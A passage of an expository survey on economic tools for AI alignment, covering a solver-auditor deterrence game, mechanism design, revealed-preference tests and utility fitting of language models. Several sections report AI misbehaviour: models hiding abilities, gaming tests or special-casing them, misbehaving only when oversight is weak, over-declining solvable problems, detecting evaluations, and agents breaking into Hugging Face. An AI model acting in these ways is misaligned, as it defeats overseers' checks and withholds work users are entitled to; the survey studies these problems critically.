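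Qiu and colleagues offer two replies. A well-informed model can help predict a less informed one, as a good student can guess where classmates will go wrong. They also prove that honesty remains close to optimal when beliefs differ, provided there are many participants and experts with varied beliefs. But that variety may be hard to find, because developers train many language models on much the same text, and adding more models doesn't help if they have all learned the same misconception. In the training experiment, three of the four copies had no instructions to deceive, so it doesn't show what happens when most participants are wrong in the same way.

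### Answers without a clear truth value

Both approaches work best on short factual questions. If a biography makes 50 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 61%. If one false claim makes the whole answer wrong, a model with a threshold of 0.75 should refuse to write the biography, though most readers would be happy with a text that has half an error on average. Kalai and colleagues suggest that counting errors is more natural in such cases.

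When a question can't be answered from the information given, a model could say "not enough information" with full confidence, or offer its best guess with a confidence near zero. Tan and colleagues leave open which response developers should reward.

The question of whether to leave a job may have no right answer. A developer could still train a model to predict whether labellers will approve of its advice, and the Brier score would reward it for reporting its actual confidence. A confidence of 60% would then mean that six in ten labellers would probably approve, which is little evidence of whether the user should resign.

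## The economics of deterrence applied to training rewards

A scoring rule can penalise a confident error only if somebody checks the answer, and checking everything a model writes would be expensive. Economists study a similar problem in crime, where the police can't watch everyone.

### Becker's model of crime

The standard economic model of crime comes from Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), first published in 1968. In the model, a person commits an offence if she expects more utility from it than from any other use of her time and resources. Offenders differ from other people in the benefits and costs they face, and not necessarily in their motives.

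Suppose a driver can save $10 by parking illegally. If one illegally parked car in five gets a $40 ticket, parking illegally costs her $8 on average, so she takes the risk. A $60 fine raises the average cost to $12 and deters her, and so does a $40 fine if wardens ticket 30% of the cars. Raising the fine costs the city almost nothing, but ticketing more cars means paying more wardens. Becker therefore asks how much enforcement is worth its cost, and accepts that some offenders should go unpunished. He also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction affects crime more than the size of the punishment.

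The chance of a ticket also depends on the wardens, who may take bribes or stay indoors when it rains. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, argued that enforcers need incentives too, such as pay high enough that they won't risk their jobs for a bribe. According to the paper *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, enforcers who are paid for each offence they detect may hold back because they expect strong deterrence to reduce their income.

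### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to two AI models that learn together. A solver answers questions, for example by writing code, and an auditor decides whether to check each answer. In the basic version, a check always reveals whether the answer is good.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
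| r_A | Solver's reward for a good answer, or for any answer the auditor doesn't check | r_M + 1.5 |
| r_M | Solver's reward when a check exposes a bad answer | |
| Ω | Solver's extra gain from a bad answer | 0.3 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a bad answer | 1 |
| r_fp | Auditor's penalty for challenging a good answer | 0.6 |
| r_audit | Auditor's cost of checking | 0.2 |

The extra gain Ω represents the pull of other training, such as RLHF that favours a plausible wrong answer over an admission of ignorance.

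A good answer earns the solver r_A whether or not the auditor checks it. A bad answer earns r_A + Ω without a check and r_M + Ω with one. If the auditor checks with probability *a*, a bad answer earns Ω − *a*(r_A − r_M) more than a good one on average. The solver is indifferent between them when

*a* = Ω/(r_A − r_M) = 0.3/1.5 = 0.2.

The auditor earns nothing by letting an answer through. If the solver behaves well with probability *g*, a check earns (1 − *g*) × r_catch − *g* × r_fp − r_audit on average, which is zero when

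*g* = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) = 0.8/1.6 = 0.5.

These probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, called mixed because both sides choose at random.

If the developer doubles the gap between r_A and r_M to 3 by punishing bad answers more heavily, the auditor's rate of checking falls to 0.3/3 = 0.1. The solver still behaves well only half the time, because the formula for *g* contains just the auditor's rewards. The auditor checks half as often, which cancels the doubled penalty. Unchecked bad answers rise from 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all answers to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%.

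The political scientist George Tsebelis described this "paradox of penalties" around 1990, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim the formula is new. The larger fine deterred the driver because the wardens kept checking as often as before. In the game, a developer who wants the solver to behave better has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, if she raises r_catch from 1 to 7.4, the solver behaves well 7.2/8 = 90% of the time.

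People don't follow the formula exactly. In laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but it also deterred offenders more than the equilibrium predicts.

### Why the rewards change during training

The developer's preferred outcome, in which the solver behaves well without any checks, isn't an equilibrium. If the auditor never checks, the solver gains by giving bad answers. Once it does, the auditor gains by checking, so the auditor starts to check and the solver improves. Checks then mostly take effort and raise false alarms, so the auditor stops, and the cycle begins again. In theory, the developer could choose fixed rewards that put the mixed equilibrium wherever she likes. But models that learn step by step may circle around it without ever settling there.

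Because the models change gradually, Agarwal and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards during training to keep the pair close to good behaviour with few checks. A controller tries different sets of rewards, which they call profiles, and favours those that have recently worked well. They don't calculate the adjustments from the formulas because a developer can't observe Ω or predict how two large models will respond.

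They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with about 7 billion parameters. The solver either writes a Python program for a given problem or declines. The auditor reads the program and either writes one test that it should fail or stays silent. The problem's own tests then settle whether the program was right. The researchers valued the possible outcomes as follows:

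| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Right program, no false alarm | 1 |
| Wrong program that the auditor catches | 0.5 |
| Solver declines | 0.1 |
| Right program, false alarm | −0.3 |
| Wrong program that the auditor misses | −1 |

These values describe what the researchers want, and the training rewards are only a means to it. Each of the 80 rounds of training had four steps:

1. The controller picked one of eight reward profiles. One paid the solver more for declining, for example, and another paid the auditor more for catching errors.
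2. The solver trained under that profile while the auditor stayed fixed.
3. The auditor trained under the same profile while the solver stayed fixed.
4. The researchers measured the average value on problems outside the training set, and the controller updated its estimate for the profile.

### Fewer wrong programs, and more refusals

The table shows how often the solver submitted a wrong program, as a share of all samples on 200 problems kept out of training.

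| Training | Wrong programs |
|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default profile | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards | 60.8% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% |

The changing rewards more than halved the rate, while the alternatives barely affected it. But two of the alternatives, the fixed right-or-wrong rewards and the solver-only training, gave no reward for declining and no penalty for errors, so they rewarded guessing in the way Kalai and colleagues describe.

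The default profile is a better comparison. It gives the solver a reward of 1 for a right program, 0.1 for declining, and a penalty of 1 for an error that the auditor catches. If the auditor caught every error, the solver would do better to decline whenever its chance of being right was below 55%. But the solver also gets 0.1 for an error that the auditor misses, so when the auditor is silent, any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining. At a check partway through training, the auditor in this pair was silent 99.7% of the time.

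Agarwal and colleagues say the auditor stopped checking because correct programs had become common, as the game predicts. That seems doubtful, because about 60% of samples on the held-out problems were still incorrect, which left plenty of errors to catch. The default profile also subtracts 2 from the auditor's reward for an invalid test and adds only 1 for a catch, which may have made it safer not to submit a test. Some of the other profiles reduce that penalty.

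It's also unclear whether the controller's choices mattered. It used each of the eight profiles 8 to 11 times in 80 rounds, and its final estimates of their values ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Switching profiles at random or using a fixed average of them might have worked as well, but the researchers report neither comparison. They also ran each method only once, so their error margins reflect differences between problems and don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

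The researchers then tested the models on 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks. The model trained with changing rewards produced wrong programs on 56.75% of problems, compared with 84% for the model trained with fixed right-or-wrong rewards. The programs its solver submitted were right more often, but it declined far more often and solved fewer problems overall. It also did worse than the untrained model on the researchers' own scale of values. That scale gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and 0.1 for declining, so a system that submits bad code and then catches it can score higher than one that declines a problem it can't solve.

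The solver mostly declined problems that it would have failed. When the researchers made it attempt every problem, it failed 99% of the LiveCodeBench problems it would have declined, compared with 85% of all LiveCodeBench problems. On the earlier set of 200 problems, it failed 86% of those it would have declined and 58% overall.

A low rate of wrong programs is informative only if the model still attempts a reasonable number of problems. In another run, the researchers trained the solver alone and gave it a reward of 0.1 for declining. It submitted wrong programs only 1% of the time, because it declined 97.5% of the time. Under those rewards, declining has a higher expected reward than attempting only when the chance of success is below 10%, so the model declined much more often than it should have. One possible cause is the training step that He and colleagues identified, which divides rewards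 by their spread. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, this step can make the 0.1 for declining count as much as a full point.

### Agents with unknown preferences and abilities

The solver-auditor game assumes that gains and losses are known, but a developer may not know what a model is trying to achieve or everything it can do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) study what rules can accomplish under this uncertainty. In their model, a designer first commits to a set of rules. The agent then reports something about itself, receives a recommendation, and acts. Its reward can depend on the report and the action, and the designer can forbid some actions.

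The central premise is that an agent can hide abilities but can't fake them. A translator who knows French and German can claim to know only French, but one who knows only French can't pass a German test. Agents can still lie about their preferences.

The premise means that the designer only has to stop agents from understating their abilities. Suppose a client pays 3 for a French translation, which takes either translator effort worth 2, while a German one takes effort worth 3. The bilingual translator can gain 1 by posing as someone who knows only French, so the client has to pay at least 4 for German work to make honesty worthwhile. The client could offer 100 for it without attracting false claims from the translator who knows only French, because that translator would fail the test.

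For such agents, Bergemann and colleagues prove a version of the revelation principle, described earlier for people who only report their preferences. Here the agent also acts, so the designer needs it to follow instructions as well as report honestly. If some set of rules can produce an outcome with a strategic agent, a direct scheme can produce the same outcome. In a direct scheme, the agent reports its preferences and abilities, and the designer recommends a plan that an agent with those abilities could carry out. The agent does best by telling the truth and following the plan.

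The scheme also has to deter combinations of lying and disobeying. An agent might understate its abilities to get more lenient rules, then use the abilities it hid to do something outside the plan.

The proof starts with any set of rules and works out what each type of agent would do under it. The direct scheme then recommends that behaviour to each type. An agent that lies about its type in the direct scheme could have imitated the same type under the original rules, because a more capable agent can send any message that a less capable one can. That imitation would have gained it nothing, so it has no reason to lie in the direct scheme.

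The result guarantees only that honesty and obedience are one equilibrium, and the same scheme may have worse equilibria. The paper, which its authors call preliminary, treats everything the agent does as a single choice under rules fixed in advance, but developers revise their rules after seeing how a model behaves. The premise can also fail, because a model that has memorised a test's answers, or that writes special cases to pass it, appears to have an ability it lacks.

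### Behaviour that nobody can check

Rewards and penalties can shape behaviour only where somebody can tell good behaviour from bad. Programming suits the solver and auditor unusually well because running tests shows whether a program works. Legal advice and scientific arguments have no such tests. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reliable outside verdict and doesn't supply one.

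Their mathematics shows that deterrence weakens as verdicts become less accurate. Suppose a judge condemns 80% of the bad answers it sees, but also 20% of the good ones. A bad answer sent to the judge is then only 60 percentage points more likely to be punished than a good one. In the earlier example, the auditor would have to send a third of answers to the judge to deter the solver, up from a fifth. If the judge condemned good and bad answers equally often, no penalty would deter bad answers.

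Agarwal and colleagues suggest guarding against a lazy auditor by sending the judge a random share of the answers the auditor leaves unchallenged, without telling the solver or the auditor which ones. Both can be penalized for a mistake the judge finds. With an accurate judge and a 5% review rate, however, a solver whose auditor never challenged anything would be deterred only if the gap between r_A and r_M exceeded 0.3/0.05 = 6. Random review also can't expose errors that the judge would miss.

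Another complaint is that language models don't weigh risks as Becker's offenders do. Agarwal and colleagues reply that they use the term "incentive" to describe training pressure. In their sense, a model has an incentive to do something if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. This is a good answer to the complaint, but it doesn't help with behaviour that nobody can check. If the judge can't tell good answers from bad, training won't systematically favour the good ones, and it may favour whatever persuades the judge.

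Training has one advantage over policing, because a model may keep its trained habits when nobody is checking, while a burglar who knows the alarm is off has no reason to hold back. On LiveCodeBench, the solver still declined problems it would have failed, even though it no longer earned a reward for doing so. But training can also teach bad habits. Bergemann and colleagues point out that if developers retrain a model whenever they detect misconduct, the misconduct that survives is the kind they don't detect. Enough rounds of this could produce a model that misbehaves only when oversight is weak, even if it doesn't understand why that works.

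## Economic experiments that measure and change a model's preferences

A developer who can't check everything a model does can still look for patterns in what it chooses. Economists study people this way by giving them small decisions with known prices or payoffs and working out which preferences could explain their choices. A language model can take the same tests, since they require only a description of the options and an answer. A model's "preferences" here are patterns in its answers, and researchers disagree about whether they are anything more.

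### Testing choices for consistency

Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on meat and tomatoes. In the first round, meat costs 2 points a unit and tomatoes cost 1, and she buys 40 units of meat and 20 of tomatoes. In the second round, the prices swap, and she buys 20 units of meat and 40 of tomatoes.

At the first round's prices, the second basket would have cost 20 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 80 points. She could have bought it with points to spare but chose the first basket, so she seems to prefer the first. At the second round's prices, the first basket would also have cost 80 points, but she chose the second, so she seems to prefer the second. No utility function can rank each basket above the other.

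The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions. If her choices imply, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that basket A is at least as good as basket B, she must never buy B when A would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some well-behaved utility function can explain a set of budget choices if and only if the choices satisfy this axiom.

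Afriat also proposed the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly choices violate the axiom. The index shrinks every budget by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. Here that happens when the budgets fall to 80 points, so the shopper scores 0.8, while a consistent shopper scores 1. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can miss a violation. If one of the baskets had cost exactly 100 points at the other round's prices, the slightest shrinkage would remove the contradiction, and she would score 1 despite violating the axiom.

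Consistency is also easy to achieve. Someone who always spends half her points on each good, whatever the prices, will pass perfectly, and so will someone who buys only tomatoes.

### A consistent chatbot in 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each of 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods, whose prices changed from round to round. Four versions of the test used different pairs of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers repeated each version 100 times and ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans. The table shows average scores on Afriat's index.

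| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, menu of 11 baskets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The model scored higher than the human participants in every version. But its scores fell sharply, and people's fell less, when the researchers wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", or asked for a choice from a menu. With the reworded prices, the model even tended to give more money to whichever person had become more expensive to pay.

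The fitted utility functions raise another doubt, because GPT-3.5 put a weight of 0.50 or 0.51 on the first good in all four versions, and its willingness to substitute one good for the other barely changed. People's weights ranged from 0.51 for money today to 0.74 for money for themselves. The model apparently divided money between itself and a stranger by much the same rule it used for meat and tomatoes, so its consistency looks more like a habit of dividing things than a view about strangers.

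Developers have long since replaced the model these scores describe. Newer work examines more closely when such tests are meaningful. *Revealed Rationality* suggests giving a model a role, an income and prices, then checking whether its choices are consistent within that role. It also suggests using the result in training as well as evaluation, since checking the axiom requires no labelled answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies six tests to a model's choice of the next token. One checks for cycles in the model's preferences. Another tests continuity by checking that if the model ranks one option above a reference point and another below it, it ranks something between the two as roughly equal to the reference point.

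### Fitting utilities to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. A model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted Thurstone's model of choice to the answers, which gives every outcome an average utility and a spread.

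The fit improved with model size. Larger models had firmer preferences, and the largest produced cycles in fewer than 1% of the triples tested. Larger models' utility for a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option over 60% of the time.

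Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models, and they find some of the values alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower utility than smaller ones did to futures in which their strongest preferences were reversed.

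The exchange rates come from a formula. For each group, the researchers fitted the curve

utility of N lives = *a* × ln N + *b*.

If two groups have the same *a* and their values of *b* differ by a gap *g*, one life in the favoured group counts as much as exp(*g*/*a*) lives in the other. With *a* = 1, a gap of 2.3 gives an exchange rate of ten to one. With *a* = 0.2, a gap of 0.46 gives the same rate. A small difference between countries can therefore make a model that hardly responds to the number of lives at stake appear to have an extreme exchange rate. Some of what looks like prejudice could be indifference to numbers, which would be a different fault.

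### Retraining towards a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They wanted a target with some democratic legitimacy, so they simulated a citizens' assembly. For each question, Llama-3.3-70B played six Americans, and each cast a vote. Their ages, jobs, incomes and home states were drawn from census data. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose each option as often as the simulated citizens did.

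On 2,550 questions kept out of training, the smaller model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The model's political preferences also moved away from the left-leaning cluster where most of the models had started. In open questions, it chose its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

The experiment shows that a developer can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target with ordinary training. The choice of target is less well supported. The simulated citizens voted separately, without the discussion a real assembly would have, and one language model played all of them. Simulated Democrats were also told not to assume far-left views, and simulated Republicans not to assume moderate ones, so it is hard to treat the political shift as the removal of a bias.

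### Wording, order and indifference

If a model's answers depend on how a question is asked, the fitted utilities may reflect the way it was asked as much as the model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the request, relabelling the options and putting software logs before the question. The utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes.

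Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that language models have stable preferences. Cook and colleagues (2026) found that preferences estimated from allocation games and job-search tasks shift with framing and become less stable as the tasks get more complex.

Both sides could be right. A correlation across hundreds of outcomes mostly reflects easy comparisons, such as a free apartment versus an asteroid strike, where the model will prefer the same outcome under any sensible wording. Changing the wording can leave nearly all of these preferences intact and still change how the model compares lives in two countries. The controversial exchange rates come from those harder comparisons.

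The order of the options causes a similar dispute. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever came first. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. GPT-4o chose the money in either order when the sum was $10,000, and the car in either order when the sum was $1,000. Averaging over both orders counts always picking the first option as an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices better.

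This is a reasonable defence of averaging, but it doesn't establish indifference in the economist's sense. Someone who values a car at exactly $3,000 should always choose $3,500 over the car. A model that kept answering "A" from $2,000 to $8,000 would have no settled exchange rate between cars and money over that range, and an average would hide this. Researchers could test the sums in between, or allow "equal" as an answer.

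### Training on an explicit utility function

Models can also be trained towards targets other than citizens' real or simulated votes. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) wrote down a utility function and trained GPT-4o on the choices that would maximise it.

They first had the model play three games that economists use to study people. In a sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees that choice before responding. In a trust game, an investor hands over money, which grows, and the recipient returns some or keeps it all. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes an equal or unequal split, and both get little if the other rejects it.

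GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people. In the prisoner's dilemma, it repaid cooperation 98% of the time, compared with 31% for human players, and it hardly reacted when the payoffs changed. Under the same instructions, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated. Telling GPT-4o to be self-interested didn't make it respond to payoffs properly, so the researchers turned to training. Their formula is

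utility = (1 − κ) × (payoff against the play it expects) + κ × (payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

The self-interested version sets κ to 0, while the moral version sets it to 0.5, giving equal weight to self-interest and to Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way.

In one training example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 34. Each player is equally likely to move first and expects others to cooperate as often as people did in the human experiments. The table compares two strategies that both cooperate when moving first and defect against a defector.

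| Response to cooperation | Payoff against expected play | Payoff against itself | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 49.7 | 81 | 65.3 |
| Defect | 51.2 | 62 | 56.6 |

The self-interested player defects for the sake of 1.5 points, and the moral player cooperates.

The moral term can favor exploiting a cooperator, so it differs from kindness. Suppose mutual cooperation pays only 45, while exploiting a cooperator pays 90 and being exploited pays 10. If everyone always exploits the first mover, each player averages 50, because roles are assigned at random. The moral version of GPT-4o returned cooperation only 32% of the time with such payoffs, but did so every time in the other five prisoner's dilemmas.

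Lu and colleagues used 400 examples for each version, all from the prisoner's dilemma and each with worked reasoning. They then estimated utility functions from play in all three games, adding terms for envy (disliking getting less than the other player) and guilt (disliking getting more).

| | Envy | Guilt | Moral weight κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
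| Self-interested version (target 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral version (target 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The moral version came close to its target for κ but kept much of the original model's guilt. The self-interested version did poorly outside the game it was trained on. It returned money in the trust game 55% of the time, although keeping everything would have earned it more. In the ultimatum game, it rejected all of the most lopsided offers, although accepting would have earned it 15 points instead of 10.

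### Moral dilemmas and prices

Lu and colleagues then asked about self-driving cars that must kill either their passengers or 20 pedestrians. All the versions approved of saving more lives. They also rated how likely they were to buy a car that would do so, from 0 to 100. The self-interested version's average rating was 88 when a coworker was in the car with it and 20 when a family member was. The moral version's ratings were 67 and 66. The self-interested version's drop looks like self-interest, but a buyer worried about her family would want a car that protects its passengers at all costs, and this version's interest in such a car was 0 when family was aboard.

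In the pricing test, two copies of the same model version sold competing products for 300 rounds. The competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price was 1.93. One set of instructions stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales.

| Instructions | GPT-4o | Self-interested | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect long-run profit | 1.84 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
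| Explore and undercut | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Training lowered prices under both sets of instructions, and the moral version charged the least. But these prices are averages of three runs each, and rewriting the instructions moved every version's price by at least as much as training did. A company that deployed the moral version and told it to protect profits would still charge more than the competitive price.

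### Games as a certification test

Three of these researchers, Chen, Hansen and Lu, want regulators to use such experiments. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* proposes that an accredited evaluator play a series of games with a model before a company deploys it in markets or institutions. The evaluator would estimate the model's utility function, compare it with people's, and check whether the estimate predicts the model's behaviour in new situations. A pricing agent would play repeated pricing games, and an agent that manages someone's money would play trust games that vary the temptation to keep the money.

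A certificate would cover one model version with particular instructions, tools and duties, and would expire if any of these changed. If the model later caused harm, developers who had passed, documented their testing and disclosed information about their reward models would be presumed not negligent, though a claimant could rebut this. A stricter regime would require insurance for high-impact systems, giving insurers a reason to demand certificates. Companies wouldn't have to publish their code or training data.

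The proposal is attractive because a number such as a guilt weight gives courts and the public something specific to argue about, unlike a promise of "fairness". But the number has to be reliable. The proposal puts GPT-4o's guilt at 0.67 and its envy at 0.18, close to the human level. The February 2026 version of Lu and colleagues' study puts them at 0.61 and 0.04. A regulator using the second set of figures would conclude that the model cares much less than people do about being treated unfairly.

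A company could also train its model to recognise the standard games and play them fairly. Chen, Hansen and Lu reply that evaluators can vary the payoffs and the story endlessly, that fair play which ignores payoffs is easy to spot, and that the law should treat this cheating like the use of devices that fool emissions tests. Varying the games should catch a crude filter, but it is less likely to catch a model that can work out that it is being tested and respond to the payoffs as a considerate person would.

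### Where models of economic agents fit badly

Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can simply substitute AI systems for people in their theories. Language models learn from economics textbooks and accounts of experiments, so a model that behaves as theory predicts in a textbook game may not do so elsewhere. Developers also can't be sure what their models are optimising. Hadfield and Koh cite a model that, after researchers trained it to write insecure code, suggested that a user with marital problems hire an assassin. A utility function fitted to the model's coding choices would probably not have predicted that suggestion.

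AI agents would still differ from people in some ways even if their preferences were perfectly clear. They might read each other's source code. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and neither gains by switching to another, but people can't commit themselves in this way. AI agents might also choose what to remember, leave messages for later copies of themselves, or change their own preferences because different ones would serve their present goals better.

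The people who deploy the agents can choose preferences strategically too. Hadfield and Koh describe a game in which each person first picks her agent's preferences and the agents then bargain. A stubborn agent gets a better deal, so everyone may pick one, and the agents then fail to reach deals that would have helped both sides.

Lu and colleagues' prices suggest a similar problem for moral agents. They also ran the moral version against the self-interested one, and the two charged 1.68 and 1.66 under the profit-focused instructions. Based on the average prices and the study's demand formula, a firm would earn about 7% more with the self-interested version if its rival used the moral one, and about 9% more if its rival used the self-interested one. The samples are small, but if the pattern held, firms free to choose would pick the version that charges customers more.

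### From the laboratory to deployment

Economists pay participants in these games according to their choices because people are less careful with imaginary money, but a language model gains nothing from points. When Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $5,000, GPT-4o's choices stayed the same. They present this as evidence that the results are robust, but it could also mean that the model treats the money as fictional. The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* are even further from actual behavior, since answering "A" has no consequences.

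A game is most informative when it closely resembles the job the model will do. In a pricing simulation, the agent sets prices as it would for a real shop, so an evaluator can use the company's actual instructions and examine the prices directly instead of estimating moral weights. When the job is less like the game, the evaluator has to rely more on the fitted utility function, and the self-interested GPT-4o's function didn't apply even from one simple game to the next. Evaluators can measure how much accuracy is lost by recording the function's predictions for a realistic task before running it, then comparing them with the results.

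In all these experiments, the researchers also decide in advance what kind of choice the model can make, such as picking a letter, dividing points or setting a price. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something their evaluators had placed outside the test. Researchers could have used a forced choice to test whether the agents preferred failing the task to attacking another company, but only if someone had thought of the attack first.
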